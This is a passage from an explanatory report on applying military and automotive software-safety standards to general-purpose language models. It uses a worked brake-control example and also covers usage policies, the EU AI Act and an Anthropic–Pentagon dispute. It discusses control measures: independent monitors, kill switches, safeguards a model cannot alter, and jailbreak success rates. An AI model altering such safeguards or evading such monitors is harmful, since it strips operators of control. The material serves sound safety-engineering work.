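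Suppose the engineer gives the depot's model a confidence score of 3 in two of its roles. For the newsletter, she scores influence at 5, safety factors at 5, testability at 2 and integration at 5. Complexity is (5 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 4, and the measure of success is 3 × 5 × 4 / 125 = 48%. For direct brake control, she scores influence at 1, safety factors at 1, testability at 2 and integration at 3. Complexity is then 2, and the measure of success is 3 × 1 × 2 / 125 = 4.8%.

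The formula ranks the two roles correctly, which no single score for the model could do. But the percentage is not a probability, and 48% is oddly low for a newsletter that cannot hurt anyone. Even a product that scored 4 out of 5 on everything would get only 51%. The formula also counts control over hardware twice, under influence and under safety factors.

Complexity is the worst fit for a general-purpose model. The department suggests assessing it by lines of code, nesting and the number of paths through the software. The program that runs a language model can be short and have few branches, so it could look simple by these measures even though the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights.

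### Wrappers, timers and removed functions

The Department of Defense says that simply trusting bought software "virtually guarantees that a hazard will occur at some point". Several of the alternatives it gives limit what the software can affect, so they can work even if the integrator never inspects the model's internals.

A wrapper is a small program that sits between the bought software and the rest of the system and lets through only data within known bounds. If the model outputs brake pressure as a number, a wrapper can reject an impossible value, but if the model writes the gate officer a paragraph saying the brakes are fine, the wrapper cannot check whether that is true. The engineer could make the output easier to check by having the model return only a truck number, the lowest pressure in the log and a recommendation to hold or release the truck. The wrapper could then find the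 lowest pressure itself and compare it with the model's figure. The department cautions that wrappers become complicated and expensive when the bought software interacts with the system in many places.

The department also suggests watchdog timers, like those carmakers use, that are independent of the process they monitor and return the system to a safe state. A watchdog would have caught the model that took 105 seconds to respond in the Talk2Drive test, but it would not catch a wrong answer that arrives on time.

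Integrators can also remove functions they do not need. One Navy programme left a file editor in an operating system so that maintenance staff could install and test patches. Sailors found it and used it to fix problems themselves, and one of their fixes overrode a safety interlock and could have launched a weapon by accident. No launch happened, but the department considered the potential for one very high.

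A model's nearest equivalent to the file editor is a tool or permission it does not need for its task. The integrator can remove these, but the abilities the model learned in training remain. The department counts modified commercial software as newly developed, so an integrator that modifies the model itself would have to put it through the full process.

### What an integrator can do at each grade

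The standard describes each level of rigor in a line or two. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives more detail, listing the tasks that apply at each grade and who does them. The guide was written for ordinary code. The table below sorts some of its tasks by who could do them for a closed general-purpose model. Each grade from 4 to 1 also includes the tasks in the rows above it, except those for SwCI 5.

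| Grade | The integrator can do alone | Needs the provider | No clear meaning for trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwCI 5 | Confirm that the function is not safety-related | Nothing | Nothing |
| SwCI 4 | Trace safety requirements to hazards; write and run safety tests; test failure modes | Test units of the program that runs the model | Trace a requirement to the part of the network that meets it |
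| SwCI 3 | Specify safe interfaces; design for faults; test whether errors could lead to a hazard | Show that tests run every statement in that program | Trace individual weights back to requirements |
| SwCI 2 | Review displays and controls; test invalid inputs; check simulators against real hardware | Analyse memory use and processing capacity | Separate critical from less critical functions inside the network |
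| SwCI 1 | Inspect its own wrappers and other code line by line | Inspect the program that runs the model line by line | Show that every variable has a predefined behaviour and that there are no unused paths |

If the provider publishes the weights and the program that runs them, the integrator can take over much of the work in the third column. The last column stays the same, because the provider cannot do the tasks in it either.

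Code coverage is easy to achieve with a language model but proves very little. At SwCI 3 and above, testers must show that their tests run every statement in the code. At SwCI 1, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In ordinary software, these checks reveal paths that the testers missed. A language model performs much the same arithmetic for almost any prompt, so a few prompts could run nearly every statement while testing hardly any of what the model has learned.

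The guide lets a programme adjust the list if the customer approves the reasons. It recommends changing which grades require a task, and rewording the task only as a last resort. Changing the grades helps when a task is too expensive, but a task that is meaningless for a network must be replaced. Bruce Nagy's fourteen tasks for AI functions, which Green summarised, are one candidate. But they extend to the algorithm's design and code, so an integrator would need the provider's help with many of them.

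An integrator can at least specify what it needs from the provider. Ye and Kelly, in *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications*, propose a "contract" that records the safety requirements an application places on a bought component and the assurance needed for each one. For the cab warning, it might specify the longest acceptable delay and the highest acceptable rate of missed warnings. If the provider cannot supply evidence that the component meets one of these limits, the engineer knows which failure her design has to withstand.

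### What military aviation authorities advise

The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) is an airworthiness advisory about neural networks and other software that learns. The Air Force says such software typically does not meet all of the service's usual verification expectations, because it can be non-deterministic and the normal tests and analyses may not be enough. The Air Force tells programme offices that they may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards and methods for showing compliance, and that they should consult its airworthiness experts early. The advisory does not specify what the tailored standards should contain.

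The Army's aviation safety office has begun revising its software safety rules for AI. According to Mutuel, the revision covers the criteria for severity, control and level of rigor, as well as how to assess defects and software changes. The office has identified seven areas of concern over the life of an AI system:

1. hazards in the data
2. whether training covers safety
3. limits on pruning, which means cutting parts out of a network to make it smaller
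4. whether the models used for training and testing are independent
5. how comprehensive the validation is
6. whether the system stays within its intended operating conditions
7. whether experience in the field feeds back into the management of risk

The provider of a general-purpose model has dealt with the first four, well or badly, before an integrator receives the model. The integrator can do its own validation and has the most control over the last two. Mutuel describes the direction of the revision but gives no finished criteria. Slides from the U.S. Army likewise list an AI criticality index and level-of-rigor tasks as work still to be done.

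Britain's Military Aviation Authority gives newer and more specific advice in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025), a notice on AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The authority says that "as far as practicable, system design choices should reduce the criticality" of the AI parts, for example by adding safety monitors, built by traditional methods, that keep the whole system within bounds. For some uncrewed aircraft, it also suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches.

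The authority recommends that early projects train a model on large, high-quality datasets, then keep it fixed and use it only within defined operating conditions. An integrator can define the operating conditions for a general-purpose model, but it did not choose the training data and may not be able to stop the provider from updating the model. The authority also says that testing AI in every foreseeable condition is infeasible and that testing cannot replace proper assurance during development. The integrator of a closed model has little evidence besides test results, so it has more reason to follow the authority's advice about design.

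DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that the Pentagon's web page on AI assurance still said only "coming soon", though a recently updated test manual covered tracking unexpected behaviour in AI systems. For civil aviation, Paul, Prince and colleagues wrote a report for the Federal Aviation Administration on assuring AI through "Overarching Properties". This approach involves checking whether developers have specified the right behaviour, whether the system follows the specification, and whether anything else it does is harmless. The last check would be the hardest for a general-purpose model, since most of what it can do is outside any one integrator's specification.

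### Moving the brakes from SwCI 1 to SwCI 2

Suppose the depot's engineer follows the British advice with the experimental truck, where the model controls the brakes and nobody can intervene. Because the truck could kill someone, adding one independent device that could stop it in time would leave the grade at SwCI 1, just as the relief valve did in the engine test cell. To lower the grade, she has to reach control category 3.

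She therefore changes the truck so that the model can only request braking, and a conventional controller completes the command. If the requests stop, the controller stops the truck. She adds an emergency brake that uses its own radar to stop the truck for an obstacle, whatever the model requests. She also gives the driver a pedal that bypasses the model, and limits the truck's speed to 18 km/h.

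The speed limit gives the driver time to react. Suppose the truck can slow by 5 metres per second every second, and an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead. At 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, the truck needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. That leaves 15 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for the driver to notice and for the brakes to take hold. At 18 km/h, it needs 2.5 metres to stop, which leaves 22.5 metres, or 4.5 seconds. A driver who needs two seconds would be too late at 36 km/h, so the pedal would not count as a safeguard at that speed.

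For the truck to qualify for category 3, several other things must be true:

- **The safeguards cover every hazardous condition.** A forward-facing radar does nothing if the model releases the brakes and the truck rolls backwards down a slope. The engineer needs safeguards against that too, such as a parking brake that the model cannot release and a sensor that detects rolling.
- **They are independent of the model and of one another.** The radar system must not use the same model to recognise obstacles, and a shared power supply could disable several safeguards at once.
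- **The model cannot change them.** It must have no tool or permission that could alter the controller, the radar or the speed limit, or it would have its own version of the sailors' file editor.
- **They work when the model fails.** Testers should make the model's output late, wrong and absent on purpose, and check that the truck still stops.
- **People keep them in use.** If drivers learn to ignore the road, or a mechanic disconnects the radar after too many false alarms, the truck no longer meets the conditions for category 3.

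The new controller will probably be SwCI 1 itself, because it now operates the brakes. However, it can be a short program with written requirements, which engineers know how to inspect line by line. This moves the hardest work from the model to software where the team can do it.

The model's own grade falls to SwCI 2, so it no longer needs the code analysis in the last row of the table. The team still cannot separate critical functions inside the network, but if the team leaves such tasks unfinished, it has to record a serious risk instead of a high one. To reach SwCI 3, the engineer would have to redesign the truck again so that avoiding a mishap did not depend on the model at all.

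The same approach works for information. For the cab warning, she could fit two separate pressure switches, each with its own warning light, and have the truck brake automatically if the pressure falls too far. The model could still explain the problem to the driver, but the driver would no longer rely on the model to find out about it.

The lower grade does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose the safeguards together fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If the model misses an obstacle ten times a year, the expected rate is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 collisions a year, or one a century. If it misses an obstacle only once in ten years, the expected rate is one collision in 10,000 years. The model is SwCI 2 in both cases, so the engineer should log every time a safeguard activates. She can collect that evidence without the provider's help.

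## Components graded before their use is known

A provider knows nothing about the depot's truck, but other suppliers have been in that position for years. The maker of a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, may sell the same part for brakes, window motors and battery packs, often before its customers have designed those systems. The car industry handles this with the safety element out of context, a component that its supplier develops and grades against an assumed use. The guidelines in part 10 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), include examples for systems, hardware and software.

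### From an assumed use to a safety manual

A carmaker normally grades a function such as emergency braking by analysing the hazards of a particular vehicle. A component supplier has no vehicle to analyse. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), an article by a consultant at a testing and certification company, describes what the supplier and the integrator do instead:

1. The supplier assumes a use. It writes down plausible hazards, driving situations and safety goals, and chooses an ASIL to match.
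2. It works out what the component must do to meet those goals, and which safety mechanisms it expects the rest of the vehicle to have.
3. It develops and tests the component against those requirements. It cannot test a whole vehicle, so it lists and justifies every step of the standard process that it leaves out.
4. It writes a safety manual, which sets out what the component guarantees and the assumptions of use, meaning the conditions the integrator must meet in return.
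5. The integrator checks each assumption against the real system and carries out the remaining tests.
6. If an assumption does not hold, the integrator works out the consequences and changes either the system or the component.

The ASIL that the supplier chose in step 1 is only a target, which Intertek says becomes valid once the integrator has finished step 5. Intertek also says that, in its experience, most integration problems come from broken assumptions rather than technical failures, and that integrators often neglect the safety manual. It sells help with these manuals and gives no figures, but the claim fits how the work is divided, since the supplier cannot see whether anyone has read the manual.

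### A microcontroller's manual

NXP's *Safety Manual for MPC5777C* (2017) covers a chip for cars and industrial machines, including systems graded as high as ASIL D. Because the chip is not tied to any one application, "no specific safety function can be specified", a difficulty that providers of general-purpose models share. NXP therefore assumed some safety functions and divided the chip's functions into three groups.

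NXP divides the chip's functions into three groups. The first runs software by reading instructions and data from memory, processing the data and writing back the results. This is the same in every product, and NXP protects it mostly with mechanisms inside the chip. The second handles input and output, which depends so much on the application that NXP leaves most of the protection to the integrator. The third contains functions such as debugging, which NXP assumes are unrelated to safety and which must not interfere with the other two groups. NXP therefore takes responsibility for running the customer's program correctly, but not for the correctness of the program itself.

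NXP counts the chip as safe when it is working correctly, signalling an internal error, in reset or completely unpowered. An unpowered chip cannot send a wrong command, but a truck whose brake controller has lost power is safe only if something else applies the brakes. NXP therefore publishes numbered assumptions about the surrounding system.

| Assumption | What the integrator's system must do |
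|---|---|
| SM_015 | Go into a safe state when the chip signals an internal error |
| SM_016 | Go into a safe state when the chip is in reset |
| SM_017 | Go into a safe state when the chip has no power |
| SM_018 | Go into a safe state when the chip has no active output |
| SM_019 | Treat endless switching between reset and normal operation as a failure |

The manual also gives time limits. Once the chip detects a fault, it takes at most 10 ticks of a 16 MHz clock (about 0.6 microseconds) to pass the fault to its error-handling unit. That unit then alerts the rest of the system within 64 microseconds in fast mode or 8 milliseconds in slow mode.

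Suppose a brake fault becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds and the rest of the truck needs 45 to react. That leaves 5 milliseconds for the chip to detect the fault and report it. The slow mode could use up more than that by itself, while the fast mode leaves about 4.9 milliseconds for detection. NXP cannot choose the mode for the integrator because both the 50 and the 45 milliseconds depend on the truck.

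### When an assumption does not hold

NXP tells an integrator who cannot meet an assumption to start with an impact analysis. The integrator may show that another solution works about as well. If it works less well, the integrator must state how much the failure rate rises. Microchip, another chip maker, also lets the integrator show that the assumption is irrelevant, for example because the system does not use that part of the chip. An integrator who does none of these things can no longer rely on Microchip's analysis of how the chip fails.

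Many of the assumptions are easy to check. The conditions in Microchip's *Mission Profile* include a supply of 1.71 to 1.89 volts, temperatures from −40 to +105 °C and 130,000 hours of operation, or about 15 years of continuous running. If a thermometer in the truck's engine bay reads 115 °C, the engineer must move the chip, cool it or buy a different one. Other assumptions take more work to check. Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements* includes the assumption that the integrator's own code keeps checking the chip's status registers and returns the system to a safe state after a fault, and somebody has to read that code to find out whether it does.

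### Strong and weak contracts

Ye and Kelly's proposed contract starts from what an application needs from a bought component. A supplier can also write a contract before any application exists. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues define a contract as a set of assumptions about a component's surroundings, paired with the behaviour the component guarantees if they hold. A safety contract is one whose guarantee matters to the hazard analysis.

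They separate two kinds of contract. A strong contract has the form "if A, then G", and its assumptions A must hold wherever anyone uses the component. A weak contract has the form "if A and B, then H". The extra assumptions B need not hold in every system, and an integrator who doesn't meet them loses only the guarantee H. NXP does not use these terms, but its timing figures fit them. The 64-microsecond limit would be a weak guarantee, because it applies only if the integrator has selected a signalling mode that provides it.

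The team tried the method on software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position. A manufacturer wanted to use the software in two different machines. The accuracy of such software can depend on the machine's physical properties, so accuracy belongs in a weak contract. A supplier can then sell the same component for both machines without promising the same accuracy in each.

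Checking the contracts against a real system can fail in three ways. Two contracts may contradict each other. The system may not meet an assumption, in which case the integrator can redesign the system, perhaps by adding a wrapper, or modify or replace the component. Or an assumption may be missing. For example, one component's timing guarantee might depend on compiler settings that a related contract for another component does not mention.

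Šljivo and colleagues attach the ASIL to the evidence for a contract, not to the contract or the component. One component can therefore have ASIL D evidence for one guarantee and much weaker evidence for another. The provider of a general-purpose model could use the same arrangement to support one narrow claim without grading everything else the model can do.

### The electric motor

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) raise an objection based on experience. One of them had advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one at each wheel. The team found that covering this variety out of context was harder than analysing one actual design.

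Even if each motor could only work or fail, the four layouts would have 2⁴ + 2³ + 2¹ + 2² = 30 combinations to consider, compared with two for a car with a single axle motor. The effects also differ, since a motor that seizes at one wheel may pull the car sideways, while a seized motor that drives the whole axle slows both wheels together.

NXP avoids much of this because running a program is the same job in every car. A language model is more like the motor, because the effects of its errors depend on who reads the output, and it has far more possible uses than the motor has layouts. The objection is very strong against a provider who wants one safety manual for every use. It is weaker against a provider who assumes a single use and excludes the others, though customers with other uses would then gain little.

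### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use the motor in a wider comparison of downstream and upstream safety. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which examines a system where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it handles frail people. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. AI companies mostly do upstream safety, testing a model's abilities and adding safeguards before anyone knows the application. The researchers compare these tests to the analysis of an element out of context.

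Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure per million hours, while attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards have succeeded in tens of percent of cases. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used, which upstream tests mostly leave out.

To join the two, they mainly propose that providers describe general ways in which models go wrong, which they call deviation classes. One is distributional shift, when a model receives data unlike its training data. A downstream engineer would then work out what that means in a particular system. If a car's AI was trained on French roads, for example, the engineer would ask whether German signs are the same size, so that the AI can read them from the same distance.

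Engineers already use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for such questions, applying a list of guidewords to each function. For the depot's brake-log summaries, "omission" would be a leak that the model fails to mention, "commission" a leak reported in sound brakes, and "other than" a pressure taken from another truck's log. A provider could help the engineer by saying which of these errors its model is prone to, and with what sort of input.

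Some dangers are too broad for guidewords. Aviation engineers treat a bursting engine as a "particular risk" because the debris can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest treating the theft of a model's weights the same way. They propose that national AI regulators study risks that cross industries, such as every transport booking system failing together, and share what they know about models with the regulators of shipping, medicine and other fields. They also outline a modular safety case, with one argument for the general-purpose model and another for the system around it.

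None of this is ready to use. The researchers call the deviation classes speculative and expect that engineers would need software to do much of the analysis, because manual analysis could not keep up with new models.

### What the car industry has written for AI

The closest thing to official guidance is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It covers AI in production vehicles, including trained models, and has sections on defining the range of inputs, setting numerical targets and arguing that an AI system is safe enough. It deals mainly with machine learning in general, not the details of particular methods. It covers how a vehicle interacts with AI outside it, but not how that AI is developed. It therefore probably excludes the development of a model that runs in a provider's data centre and sends answers to a truck, though ISO says others may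 use the document as a reference where they have no guidance of their own.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI component that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The specification covers the AI system and its model, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and the non-AI parts. This division works because the estimator has one job, for which the carmaker can set a requirement.

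Even for purpose-built AI, the requirement can be hard to obtain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done that for Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and a person must take over when asked. A supplier of an element out of context would have to guess those error rates too.

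The gap is wider for language models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that general-purpose AI can exceed the bounds of assurance methods designed for specific contexts. In the Talk2Drive study, Feakins and colleagues tried to build a safety argument from ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault. They considered only delayed steering, but still had to mark parts of the argument incomplete. For instance, they could not say how a safety monitor for the model would work. An integrator would also be largely unable to use one of the methods they took from ISO/PAS 8800, training a model on human feedback.

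In March 2026 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026), a preliminary project, as the first part of a series with much the same scope as ISO/PAS 8800. The third edition of ISO 26262 should appear in the second quarter of 2028, according to Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026).

### A draft element for a language model

A provider could still attempt a safety element for one narrow job. The job ought to need language, since a short program can find the lowest pressure in a brake log. Suppose the provider assumes that its model will read mechanics' typed notes at the depot gate and flag trucks with an unrepaired brake fault. The manual might come down to this:

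| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Assumed role | Reads the notes on one truck and answers "flag" or "clear". An officer decides whether to release the truck, using other checks that do not depend on the model |
| Assumed grade | SwCI 2 (catastrophic severity, control category 3) |
| Assumption 1, input | Each request contains only the notes on one truck, in English, under 500 words, about a listed type of truck |
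| Assumption 2, configuration | The integrator uses the exact model version, instructions and settings that the provider tested |
| Assumption 3, safe state | The system holds the truck if the answer is late, missing or anything but the two permitted words |
| Guarantee | The model flags at least 99.9% of notes that describe an unrepaired brake fault |
| Evidence | A test on randomly chosen notes that describe such faults, with right answers that experts agreed in advance |

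The guarantee determines how many notes the provider needs to test. If the model missed one note in 1,000, its chance of passing n tests without a miss would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so a provider that tests 2,995 notes and finds no misses can claim the guarantee with 95% confidence. A guarantee of one miss in a million would require about three million notes.

A miss rate of one in 1,000 can be tolerable for brakes largely because the model is assumed to work alongside other checks. If those checks also miss one fault in 1,000, and their misses are independent of the model's, both will miss only one fault in a million.

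### Where the draft holds and where it breaks

Assumption 3 is the most like NXP's. The engineer can implement it with a timer and a few lines of code, and it means the provider doesn't have to guarantee a response time, which is hard to do from tests. In the Talk2Drive study, GPT-5.2 never took more than 4.5 seconds on any of 30 commands, but that is too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as 9.5% of all commands would take longer. NXP's 64-microsecond limit, by contrast, comes from the chip's design.

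Assumption 2 relies on the provider to change the version number whenever it changes the model, as RobotCorp's safety claim did.

Assumption 1 is the weakest. A chip maker can test a part near both ends of its voltage range and has good physical reasons to expect it to work in between. Sentences have no such range, and one word can reverse their meaning, as in "leak fixed" and "leak not fixed". Suppose 1% of the depot's fault notes use local abbreviations that were not in the provider's test, and the model misses half of those. The overall miss rate is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%, six times the 0.1% the provider guaranteed. Every note is still in English, under 500 words and about a listed truck, so the engineer could check all three assumptions and find nothing wrong even though the guarantee no longer holds.

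The chip's guarantees are partly statistical too, since NXP supplies estimated rates for random hardware failures. But those failures come from causes such as physical damage and stray particles, which have little to do with what the customer's program means. A model's misses depend on the wording of its input, so if a mechanic's abbreviation causes one miss, it will probably cause another the next time that mechanic uses it.

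A provider could copy NXP more closely and guarantee only that its computers carry out the model's arithmetic correctly. That guarantee would hold in every use, but it would hardly help the depot, because a model can miss a brake fault even when its arithmetic is correct.

The evidence also depends on somebody deciding what the right answers are. Feakins and colleagues compared their four models with a simple set of keyword rules, and the models agreed with the rules on 57% to 70% of commands. The researchers were careful not to call this agreement accuracy. The rules and all four models responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left. In another test, the speech recogniser reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to "you", and Gemini still output a command to stop. A test that counted only matching answers would score both as successes. Mechanics' notes will contain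 similar cases, such as "pedal a bit soft, look at it next week", and the experts would have to agree on the right answers to them before the test began.

The draft needs a second guarantee, because a model that flagged every truck would meet the first one, but the officer would soon stop reading the flags.

If another depot writes its notes in Spanish, the integrator has much the same choices as with a chip. It can add a translator, which then needs its own grade, ask the provider to test Spanish notes, or test them itself and accept whatever miss rate it finds. Reports of misses in service would help everyone who uses the element, so the provider should require integrators to report all failures in the field, as NXP does.

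Despite its faults, the draft would spare a depot work that it might never manage alone. A depot that sees 50 notes a year describing unrepaired brake faults would need about 60 years to collect 2,995 of them, while a provider could gather them from many fleets. But the provider would have to repeat this for each role, which makes sense only for jobs that many customers share. Few of the agents that GenAI.mil's users have built for themselves are likely to do such a job.

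## Assumptions of use and usage policies

Customers accept assumptions of use in exchange for a supplier's safety claims. NXP's customers agree to put the machine into a safe state when the chip loses power, and in return they can rely on NXP's analysis of how the chip fails. The provider of a general-purpose model gives integrators a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model, and usually a system card, which describes how the provider tested it. An engineer could build some of the conditions in usage policies into a truck, but the provider makes no safety claim in return that she could rely on.

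### Bans and conditions

Some clauses forbid a use, so the depot's engineer has to look for another model or another solution. Others allow the use if the customer meets a condition, which gives her some information about how to build the system.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone from app users to companies that build products on its models. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. Anthropic bans designing weapons and writing software for targeting or fire control. It also bans helping anyone destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport systems. The policy is less clear on whether a customer may use Claude to run a water plant. The infrastructure ban covers only disruption and unauthorised access, and Anthropic sets conditions for controlling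 industrial processes. However, a reminder later in the policy lists critical infrastructure as prohibited without limiting the ban to disruption and unauthorised access.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban developing, buying or using weapons, and require OpenAI's approval for national security work. They also ban automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as critical infrastructure, medicine and "product safety components". Although worded as a ban, this second rule works as a condition, because the use becomes acceptable once a person reviews the actions.

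Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates violence but has no clause that names weapons. It requires human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare and employment. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) also ban clinical use and the use of "Robotics Models" for safety-critical work, including transport. Google defines these as models that can control robots or other robotic hardware, so it is unclear whether an ordinary Gemini model connected to a brake controller would count.

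Meta lets customers download the weights of Llama 4, released in April 2025, under a licence with an acceptable use policy. The policy bans using the model for military purposes or to operate critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery, though Meta has allowed US national security agencies to use Llama since November 2024. Many other open-weight models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict use.

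The table rates the main clauses on three tests.

| Clause | Type | Is it specific? | Can the integrator check it? | Can the provider detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a controller independent of the model enforces limits such as speed and force | Condition | Yes | Yes, by inspecting the equipment | Hardly ever |
| Anthropic: a qualified person can stop the equipment, which also goes into a safe state if the connection fails | Condition | Mostly, but with no time limit | Yes, by testing | Hardly ever |
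| Anthropic: a qualified person reviews advice and decisions in eleven areas, such as medicine and credit | Condition | The areas are, but "meaningfully review" is not | Partly | Rarely |
| OpenAI: a person reviews high-stakes actions | Condition worded as a ban | The areas are, but the review is not | Partly | Rarely |
| Google: no safety-critical use of robotics models | Ban | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes, from logged requests |
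| Anthropic and OpenAI: no weapons work | Ban | Anthropic's is detailed, OpenAI's is one line | Yes | Sometimes, from the content of requests |
| Meta: no operation of transport or heavy machinery | Ban | Yes | Yes | No, if the customer runs the weights itself |

Providers can detect breaches only from what customers send them. Google logs paid customers' prompts and responses for a limited time to look for violations, and Anthropic has a team that monitors use. A provider may recognize a request to design a warhead, but it can't tell from a stream of brake-pressure readings whether the truck has an independent speed limiter.

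A fourth test is whether the integrator can learn from the clause what is no longer true of the model if someone breaks the rule. None of the clauses passes. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the customer may lose access. Google tells robotics customers that it guarantees nothing about safety and that they operate the hardware "completely at your own risk".

Losing access to the model is also a failure mode. If Anthropic suspended a customer's account over something that happened in the newsletter office, the cab warning could stop working too. The engineer should treat a suspension like a broken connection and test what the truck does when the warning is unavailable.

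### The truck under Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's rules for hardware come closest to assumptions of use. Anthropic asks customers to assess what could go wrong, how badly people could be hurt, and how much control the user keeps relative to the model's autonomy. A defence analyst needs much the same information to assign a criticality grade. But Anthropic has no scale for turning the answers into a grade, and it applies the same requirements to every use on its list of high-risk physical actions.

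Suppose a civilian haulage firm gave Claude the depot's five roles. Using Claude in the experimental truck would break the policy because nobody can intervene in the braking. The redesigned truck has a conventional controller, a bypass pedal and an independent speed limit, so using Claude there would comply.

The conditions would still not justify a lower grade. Anthropic requires a qualified person to be able to stop the equipment "at any time", but does not say how quickly the equipment must stop or how much warning the person needs. The driver in the earlier example could press the pedal at any time, but at 36 km/h she would still hit the obstacle. The truck could therefore satisfy the policy and remain in control category 1.

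None of these conditions applies to the other four roles. Anthropic exempts systems that monitor or report on equipment without controlling it, and none of its eleven areas for high-risk advice covers vehicle maintenance. The cab warning is SwCI 1, like direct brake control, but the firm only has to follow the policy's general rules for it. Anthropic also exempts code that a qualified person reviews before it runs on equipment, which would probably cover RobotCorp's coding agent.

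Other providers would treat the same truck differently. Nobody can review each brake command at driving speed, so OpenAI's review requirement probably rules out direct control unless the company grants an exception. Meta forbids it outright, and Google forbids it if the model counts as a robotics model. An engineer who switches providers to avoid shared defects therefore has to check whether the new provider permits the same role.

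The conditions can also change while the model stays the same. In its 2025 *Usage policy update*, Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only to outputs shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for the listed purposes. A chip's safety manual can change too, but an integrator who has already bought the chip keeps the right to use it.

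### System cards and the European minimum

Unlike usage policies, system cards provide evidence, which can help an integrator choose between models or spot a weakness to test for. But Anthropic does not connect the results in its cards to the conditions in its usage policy. The engineer cannot use the two documents to establish, for example, that a model will miss at most one brake fault in 1,000 if she keeps each note under 500 words.

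Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables the companies to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents.

| What Annex XII requires | What it would tell the haulage firm's engineer |
|---|---|
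| Tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into | Whether the provider had anything like brake logs in mind, unless the answer is as broad as "text tasks" |
| Usage policies and licence | The bans and conditions she must follow |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and what she needs to integrate it | How to design the interfaces and wrappers |
| Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a log will fit, though not whether the model understands it |
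| Release date, means of distribution and relevant software versions | Part of what she needs to identify the model she tested |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Very little about safety |
| Type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected it | Clues about inputs the model may handle badly |

The annex has no entry for error rates, known failure modes or safe states, so a provider could argue that it has met the minimum without describing any way its model can fail. The general duty in Article 53 is more demanding, because a model's limitations are hard to understand without such a description, but the article also protects trade secrets. Providers of free and open-source models that publish their weights, architecture and usage information are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act's other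 duties depend partly on what the integrator builds.

A provider could fill the gap by writing a few pages for each common job, like the draft for mechanics' notes. The first row of the table is a natural place to start. Annex XII allows this but does not require the provider to test the model in a named role.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

A customer can also refuse the conditions, as the Department of Defense did in the winter of 2025–26 while discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil.

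Anthropic already had a looser policy for the department than for the public, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

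Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It was also concerned that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had based the proposed limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

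Hegseth replied that other vendors had not raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic's terms restricted the department more than the law did, that it wanted an approval role in operations, that it had become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a real operation. Thayer (2026) argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a vendor may decline the government's business but creates operational uncertainty if it supplies critical AI and keeps control over lawful military uses.

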